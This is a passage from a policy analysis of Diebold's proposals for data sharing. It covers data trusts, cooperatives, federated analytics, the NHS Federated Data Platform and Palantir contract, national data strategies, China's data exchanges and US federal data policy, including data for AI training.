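Diebold is too confident that a consortium will eventually reach its tipping point. If the $3 million were a yearly cost, a group of five would lose money every year and probably break up. Real firms also differ. The firm with the best data contributes the most and may gain the least, so it has good reason to stay out, which would make the pool less valuable.

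Some consortia do grow very large. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, an archive of social science data, had 22 members in 1962 and now has more than 825, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Role of Data Institutions* (2024). But its members pay money for access, so it works more like a subscription library than the exchange Diebold describes. About 30 of its staff work full time on making the data more usable. Central staff like these may also help a young consortium, because they reduce the work each contributor has to do.

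### Data trusts and UK Biobank

In a data trust, individuals or organisations give an independent trustee their rights to make decisions about data. The trustee then shares the data for an agreed purpose and for the benefit of the people or organisations who gave up those rights. Trusts need a lot of money and skilled staff, and they can conflict with privacy laws that give rights to individuals. They also depend on public confidence, and Diebold's example of a failed trust, inBloom, never won it.

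UK Biobank, Diebold's main example of a working trust, holds genetic data that more than 500,000 people have donated for research. It meets much of the definition because it stands between donors and researchers. But the definition also requires a trust to make decisions that benefit the people in the dataset, while Diebold says UK Biobank has a duty to share data for the benefit of the UK public. A donor may gain nothing from a particular study and still bear the risk of a leak.

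Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor whose views appear in the National Academy of Sciences volume, expects more of a data trust. She wants groups of people to pool their data rights and choose how far to take part. UK Biobank is further from this model because its donors give their data to an existing research project.

In April 2026, reports emerged that sellers on overseas commercial platforms were offering de-identified data about UK Biobank's participants. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the main problem was data moving beyond approved research without permission. Inoue also argues that oversight should continue after researchers have been checked and given access, and that research institutions should answer for what happens to the data. In November, UK Biobank was preparing to reopen in stages, with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions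 and more active monitoring for misuse, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

This failure does matter for the model, because a trustee's main power is to decide who gets the data, and that power is of little use once a recipient has a copy. Nonrivalry makes data attractive to share, but it also makes a leak hard to reverse, because the trustee can't take back every copy. A trust could reduce the danger by having researchers analyse the records on its own secure computers instead of downloading them.

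Diebold recommends that federal agencies, including those responsible for health, education and the environment, create and operate data trusts in their own fields. But an agency that runs a trust isn't an independent intermediary, as the definition requires, especially if other parts of the government want the data. It would be better for the agency to fund the trust and leave decisions about access to a board it doesn't control.

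### Data cooperatives and their finances

Members of a data cooperative own and run it, pool their data and negotiate with buyers as a group. Diebold compares this to collective bargaining by a labour union. In 2023 the Driver's Seat Cooperative offered gig workers an app that combined data from their jobs and helped them increase their earnings. It also sold group-level findings to local governments for transport planning and paid dividends to its members.

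Diebold acknowledges that data cooperatives aren't always financially viable. One person's data is worth little, so a cooperative needs many members, but it has to pay them enough to join without spending more than it earns. If a hypothetical cooperative with 5,000 members sold $100,000 of data a year, each member would get $20, minus costs. Few people would join for that. Drivers might join for an app that shows them which hours pay best, and treat the dividend as a small extra.

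Diebold gives no membership or income figures for Driver's Seat, so the example shows how a data cooperative works but not whether one can support itself.

Diebold wants agencies that already deal with cooperatives or unions, such as the Department of Agriculture and the National Labor Relations Board, to discuss the idea with the groups they oversee. Farming looks like the best place to start because small farmers worry that large agricultural companies will use their data to profit at their expense, and many already know how a cooperative works.

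### Federated analytics

In federated analytics, researchers send their analysis to the organisations that hold the data, instead of collecting the data in one place. For example, a researcher who wants to know how often a drug causes a rash could send the same question to three hospitals. If they reply that 30 of 200, 10 of 100 and 10 of 50 patients had a rash, the researcher can calculate a combined rate of 50 out of 350, or about 14 percent, without any patient's record leaving its hospital.

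Even in this simple case, the method works only if all three hospitals define a rash the same way. And if one hospital had given the drug to only one patient, its answer would reveal what happened to that patient. So Diebold's statement that the method doesn't reveal any specific patient's data is too strong for small groups.

Diebold recommends more federal funding for research on federated analytics but warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". The computing can be expensive, there are few large-scale examples to copy, and many institutions lack the equipment or don't want to take part. Diebold's deeper objection is that federated analytics offers a technical answer to social distrust and conflicts between countries' laws. It therefore makes sense mainly when ordinary sharing isn't feasible.

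The objection is right, but the conclusion may be too narrow. UK Biobank was able to share data with researchers around the world, and some of it still ended up for sale. For genetic data, it seems wiser to keep the records in place by default and make researchers explain why they need a copy.

### The NHS platform

Diebold's other example of a data trust is the Federated Data Platform of England's National Health Service (NHS). Writing before the NHS had awarded the main contract, Diebold described it as a single centralised platform for all health data, open to individuals and the private sector.

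The actual platform's software sits on top of existing systems and doesn't copy everything into a single database, as Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*. Each hospital trust (an NHS body, not a data trust) controls its own version. According to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform explained*, organisations can exchange personal information where the law allows it, for instance when a patient leaves hospital for a care home.

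The platform doesn't meet Diebold's definition of a data trust because no independent trustee makes decisions on patients' behalf. Despite its name, it isn't purely federated analytics either, since some personal records move.

A group led by Palantir, an American data company, won the contract in November 2023. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but the health minister James Frith told MPs in November 2026 that it will end in 2029 (Stan 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The NHS will start looking for a replacement in late 2027. Critics object to the views of Palantir's founders and to the risk of depending on one supplier.

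Some patients have responded by refusing to share their data. Frith told MPs in a letter that there were about 20,000 opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 more over four months in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). Frith blamed the recent rise on increased media interest and was worried about mistrust of Palantir.

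The recent rise in opt-outs is only about 0.1 percent of England's population. In 2021, two years before Palantir won this contract, a plan to collect data from family doctors pushed the opt-out rate from below 1 percent to above 5 percent. Palantir's reputation is a problem the NHS can fix by changing suppliers. But the larger rise in 2021 suggests that many patients also dislike officials collecting their records without asking, which a new supplier wouldn't change.

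Hospitals have been more willing to join. By the end of May 2026, 170 trusts had signed up and 139 were live, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026). Far fewer were using the platform's individual tools at the end of March, when 39 trusts were benefiting from the tool for scheduling operations and five were using the tool for managing cancer patients.

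These numbers don't show that hospitals freely chose the platform. The platform isn't formally compulsory, but the government expects every NHS provider to join it and start using its core products by 2028/29, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a tool that helps hospitals discharge patients. Among patients who stayed more than a week, the average wait to leave after doctors declared them fit fell by about 14 percent. NHS England compared the year before the tool arrived with the year after, so other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the fall. The gain is still plausible. It came from connecting records for the hospitals' own use, without a data trust or any sharing with outside researchers.

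## A national data strategy and a National Data Foundation

Partnerships, trusts and the other models organise data sharing one project at a time. A national data strategy is a government plan for how the public and private sectors across a country protect, share, move and produce data. Diebold (2023) argues in *Comparing Data Policy Priorities Around the World* that every country needs a coherent strategy with four components.

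Data protection sets the rules for handling personal data. Data sharing covers exchanges among companies and public bodies. Diebold uses "data access" mostly to mean whether data can cross national borders. Data production means deliberately creating valuable new datasets. Data production matters most for the data divide, because data has to be collected before anyone can share it.

### Five governments compared

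In September 2023, Diebold applied the four components to China, India, Singapore, the UK and the EU, but left out the United States because it had no clear national approach.

| | Protection | Sharing | Access across borders | Production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Laws bind companies but barely limit the state | Large internet platforms must give data to government | Companies must store data in China | Yes, through industrial policy |
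| India | Draft law only | Framework for nonpersonal data | Undecided | Planned datasets in fields such as health |
| Singapore | A law that leaves room for business use | Between businesses, with contract templates | Free flow | No |
| UK | Several laws, including its own version of the EU's | Between public bodies, and between banks and other firms | Free flow | No |
| EU | The strictest law in the world | Shared "data spaces" and donated data | Only to countries with equivalent privacy rules | No |

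The entry for India was out of date when Diebold's report came out. India's parliament had passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act a month earlier, in August 2023, and Diebold's own footnote dates the Act to 2023. Diebold also credits India with policies on sharing and production that were only proposals in an expert committee's draft. The UK bill that Diebold liked for being more permissive than EU law never passed, and Parliament enacted a successor in 2025.

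Singapore comes closest to what Diebold wants. It has no data minimization rule and supports the free flow of data, but it has no policy on data production. Only China had one in force, so the main example of such a policy comes from the government Diebold criticises most. The comparison has no figures on results, so it can't show that Singapore's companies innovate more because the country dropped data minimization.

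### Diebold's plan for the United States

Diebold wants a federal privacy law based on risk. Companies would face strict rules for medical histories and financial records, and lighter ones for less sensitive data. People could see and delete their data, within limits, but couldn't sue companies for breaking the law.

Sorting data by risk makes sense, but how sensitive a record is depends on what a company can work out from it. A shopping receipt that lists prenatal vitamins probably reveals a pregnancy, even though it isn't a medical record. The ban on private lawsuits also needs a better argument than Diebold gives. Singapore, which Diebold praises for its balanced approach, lets people sue a business that causes them a loss by breaking the country's privacy law.

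Diebold proposes a National Data Foundation to increase data sharing and production, through which the government would invest in data much as it invests in science. The foundation could write technical standards and best practices for sharing different types of data, and coordinate the collection of more data across the country. ITIF recommends the idea to Congress in almost the same words.

The proposal is only four sentences long. Diebold doesn't give the foundation a budget, explain whether it could require anyone to hand over data, or decide whether it would be a new agency or part of an existing one.

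These details determine what the foundation could achieve. With money alone, it could pay a city to put pollen monitors in a neighbourhood that has none, or cover a hospital's costs of anonymising records. It could do little about a company that refuses to share at any reasonable price. A power to demand data would solve that problem but, like the EU's Data Act, might discourage companies from collecting it.

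The foundation's legal home matters because other agencies already do parts of this work. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs grant competitions, and NIST writes standards. Diebold's barriers report, published 20 days later, assigns NIST the job of helping with data standards. Like a data trust, the foundation would need legal protection from other agencies that want its records.

The idea is most convincing for data that would help many people a little but that no single buyer would pay for. Governments fund basic science for much the same reason.

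### Had nobody tried before?

Diebold wrote in *The United States Can Learn from China's New National Data Administration* (April 2023) that there had been "no attempt to establish a comprehensive national data strategy" to use data as an economic asset or build national data infrastructure. Two earlier federal efforts make this only partly true.

| | Federal Data Strategy | National Secure Data Service | National Data Foundation |
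| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | 2019 strategy | 2017 proposal, with a trial authorised in 2022 | 2023 proposal |
| Data covered | Federal agencies' own | Mainly government records | Public and private |
| Purpose | Better management and use | Linking records for statistics | Funding, standards and more collection |

Diebold acknowledged the Federal Data Strategy in an interview for Marketplace's *How countries around the world shape their data policy* (2023), but said there "hasn't really been any work" on it. The strategy also covers only the federal government's own data, so it doesn't contradict the claim.

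The National Secure Data Service is a better counterexample. According to *Legislation and Alignment* by NCSES, the statistics centre within NSF, Congress set up a commission in 2016 to develop a national strategy for using data to evaluate government programs. The commission proposed the service in 2017. In August 2022, eight months before Diebold's commentary, Congress authorised a five-year trial to prepare for "government wide data linkage and access infrastructure". NCSES manages the trial and has overseen nearly 40 projects to inform the service's design, according to its *Demonstration Projects*.

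Suppose researchers need to link a job-training program's list of trainees with another agency's earnings records to find out whether the program works. The service is meant to make such links possible, but only for statistical purposes. Researchers could learn whether trainees earned more on average, but a benefits office couldn't use the linked records to cut a trainee's payments.

Diebold was right that nobody had tried to write a strategy for the whole economy, but wrong about infrastructure. The trial restricts linked records to statistical use. Diebold's ideal framework would leave out this limit because it is a form of purpose specification.

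### China's coordination and its surveillance

In 2023, China announced a National Data Administration to coordinate data sharing across industries and government bodies. Diebold condemns China's surveillance and its nationalisation of personal data held by companies, but recommends that every nation take a coordinated approach. In the meantime, Diebold suggests smaller steps, such as a data-sharing partnership between the federal health department and the health care industry.

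Diebold's view of the new agency had become more negative by September. The comparison of national policies uses the agency as an example of a country's pursuit of "greater social control" and describes the data sharing it requires from internet platforms as one-way.

The best account of the results is *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The brief argues that China put state control first, allowing companies to trade data only after it had passed laws that let officials oversee them, and that making data easier to trade also makes it easier for the state to use.

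This makes it hard to copy only part of China's approach, but coordination doesn't always need that kind of control. A government can require a common data format without reading the data. Under the UK's Open Banking rules, for example, national banks must make data available in a standard format so that other companies can build services with it.

China's results are mixed. The share of data trades that went through official exchanges, or that traders registered with them, rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024, though the 20 percent includes deals that the parties may have arranged privately. The Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing exchanges together traded about 10 billion renminbi in 2023, roughly 5 percent of a market estimated at more than 200 billion renminbi (about $30 billion) a year. Published figures are incomplete and sometimes conflict.

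Datasets on local exchanges are often duplicates or of low quality, and 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. So the number of datasets is a poor way to compare China with the United States. Chinese local and provincial governments had published 478,205 open datasets by 2025, compared with 363,521 on the US government's data.gov in August 2026.

Private companies have been reluctant to join the state-run exchanges. Technology firms want to keep data that gives them an advantage, and they are wary after the government's 2020 crackdown on their industry. As of 2023, government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange.

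China has also tried to turn data into a financial asset, which Diebold's commentary might seem to favour. Since 2024, companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Some financiers went further and issued securities backed by data, but China stopped approving new ones in June 2026. Underwriting standards were doubtful, and local governments' financing companies were using the securities to get around debt limits.

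One practical success was in Wuhan, where a system that combines public traffic data helped improve drug deliveries. The commission's staff think such experiments are valuable enough for Congress to consider a national data strategy that treats data as an economic asset. But the Wuhan system needed only useful public data and someone who wanted it. The exchanges and balance-sheet rules are much weaker evidence for a national strategy.

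### Training data for AI

Diebold also writes in the comparison that countries that want to lead in AI need policies that balance data protection with the benefits of collecting and using data. In the Marketplace interview, Diebold said that the United States was jumping ahead to the goal of AI leadership when "data is the fundamental".

The usual argument is that a model learns patterns from examples, so it will probably do badly on patients or machines unlike any in its training data. Better data should therefore produce better models, and a country whose developers can get more of it should have an advantage. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, reports that data has become a "more winnable" area for China while the United States restricts China's access to technology.

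The argument is right about how models learn, though developers can also improve them with more computing power or better training methods. It is less clear that a national strategy would supply the data developers need. The USCC staff write that leading developers have largely used up the open web, so public text no longer gives anyone much of an advantage. The scarce data is inside firms and institutions, in factory records, private databases and readings from machines that never go online.

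A robot maker that shares its records may lose customers to its competitors. This risk supports Diebold's view that data silos contain valuable data, but it also explains why they are hard to open. If the company expected to lose $20 million in sales, a National Data Foundation would have to pay it at least that much to share willingly. If competitors only won those same sales, the public would have paid to move customers between companies. The payment makes sense only if sharing leads to better or cheaper robots.

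Even the Chinese government, which has far more power over companies than an American foundation would, hasn't persuaded its technology giants to share data freely. An American strategy would probably do better to start with data that the government owns or pays for. Such data may greatly improve a specialised model, such as one that forecasts the weather, even if it does little for a general chatbot.

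### Federal data policy since 2025

The US government has mostly taken this approach. There is no evidence that Diebold's reports influenced it, and several of the measures build on work that began before the reports.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train models, according to the American Institute of Physics. It also proposes that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive datasets their AI models use. Agencies would consider the impact of a researcher's earlier datasets when awarding grants, which would give scientists a career reason to share data. The plan also calls for secure computing environments at NSF and the Department of Energy, where researchers could work with restricted federal data under controlled access.

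NSF has since launched Integrated Data Systems and Services, which is probably the nearest thing to a National Data Foundation. It will fund national systems that help researchers find, use and share scientific data. NSF previously had no program dedicated to running such systems. The program serves science and education and, unlike Diebold's proposed foundation, isn't meant to change how the whole economy shares data. NSF also chose 10 datasets, on subjects from shipwrecks to premature birth, for its pilot of a national AI research resource.

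In November 2025, an executive order on the "Genesis Mission" launched an AI platform for science that will use federal datasets and the national laboratories' supercomputers, CIO Dive reported. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* of March 2026, the White House asked Congress for resources to put federal datasets into "AI-ready formats" for companies and universities.

Senators Ted Budd and Andy Kim introduced a bill on the same subject that month. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026), NIST would have a year to write standards for open government data, and the White House would then require every agency to adopt them. The data would have to be accurate when published, easy to download, readable by people and machines, and protective of privacy. A House bill would have NIST write only voluntary guidelines. The House Science Committee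 approved it 29 to 0, with an amendment to keep the guidelines consistent with privacy law.

The Senate's approach looks better, because agencies that are short of money and staff can easily ignore a voluntary guideline. But even a legal duty may take years to have much effect. The OPEN Government Data Act became law in 2019, and agencies had until 30 September 2026 to publish full inventories of their data, including entries for datasets they can't release. FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) quotes Kirsten Dalboe, who chairs the council of federal chief data officers, as saying that listing every dataset by that date would "probably be very difficult". The USCC staff want Congress to consider giving agencies six months to list their data and estimate its value, but six months seems optimistic.

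### Data across borders

Diebold also wants the United States to commit to the free flow of data between countries and oppose restrictions on it. American policy has moved the other way. In October 2023, weeks after Diebold's report, the US Trade Representative withdrew support for proposed World Trade Organization rules that would have protected these flows. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has banned or restricted transfers of large amounts of sensitive personal data, such as genomes and precise locations, to China and five other countries.

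For ordinary trade, Diebold has a good case. A small company with customers in 10 countries shouldn't need a data centre in each. China is different because, by Diebold's own account, its laws give the police access to personal data that companies hold. An American genetic database stored there could aid the surveillance that Diebold condemns, but the plan makes no exception for such cases.

A narrow limit on sensitive data going to a few hostile governments would be consistent with free flows elsewhere and with Diebold's principle that protection should depend on risk. China has relaxed some of its own restrictions. According to the USCC staff, it has exempted categories such as cross-border commerce from security reviews and simplified the reviews that remain.

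### Disappearing datasets and a rival strategy

The government is preparing some of its data for AI, but it has been losing other data. Dozens of federal datasets have disappeared under President Trump, and agencies have removed or altered hundreds of data categories, according to a Federation of American Scientists tracker cited in FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026). Many of the changes affected data that didn't suit the administration's political aims.

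In the Federation of American Scientists' *Why America Needs Data Policy* (2026), Denice Ross and Melanie Klein blame the damage on lost staff and expertise, funding cuts and a "patchwork of outdated and brittle policies". Ross, a former US chief data scientist who leads the federation's work on data policy, thinks the loss of staff and expertise may be the hardest part to repair.

Diebold's strategy has a component for producing data but none for preserving it. This is a serious gap. Ross's job in government was to help agencies break down their figures to see which communities were being left behind, and if an agency drops those breakdowns, the data divide widens even if everything else becomes easier to share. A National Data Foundation under the president's control could drop them too, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring that important datasets be kept.

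The Data Foundation, a Washington nonprofit with no connection to Diebold's proposed foundation, began work on a national data strategy in September 2026. Its president, Nick Hart, called the 2019 strategy "an important first step" but wants to move from a federal plan to a national one, much as Diebold did.

The Data Foundation is starting with meetings of officials, privacy scholars, technology companies and others, and will publish a draft for public comment. It leaves the participants to work out the balance between transparency and privacy, while Diebold had already decided to drop data minimization. The slower process may produce a vaguer plan, but inBloom's failure is a good reason to ask people about their data before building a system to share it.
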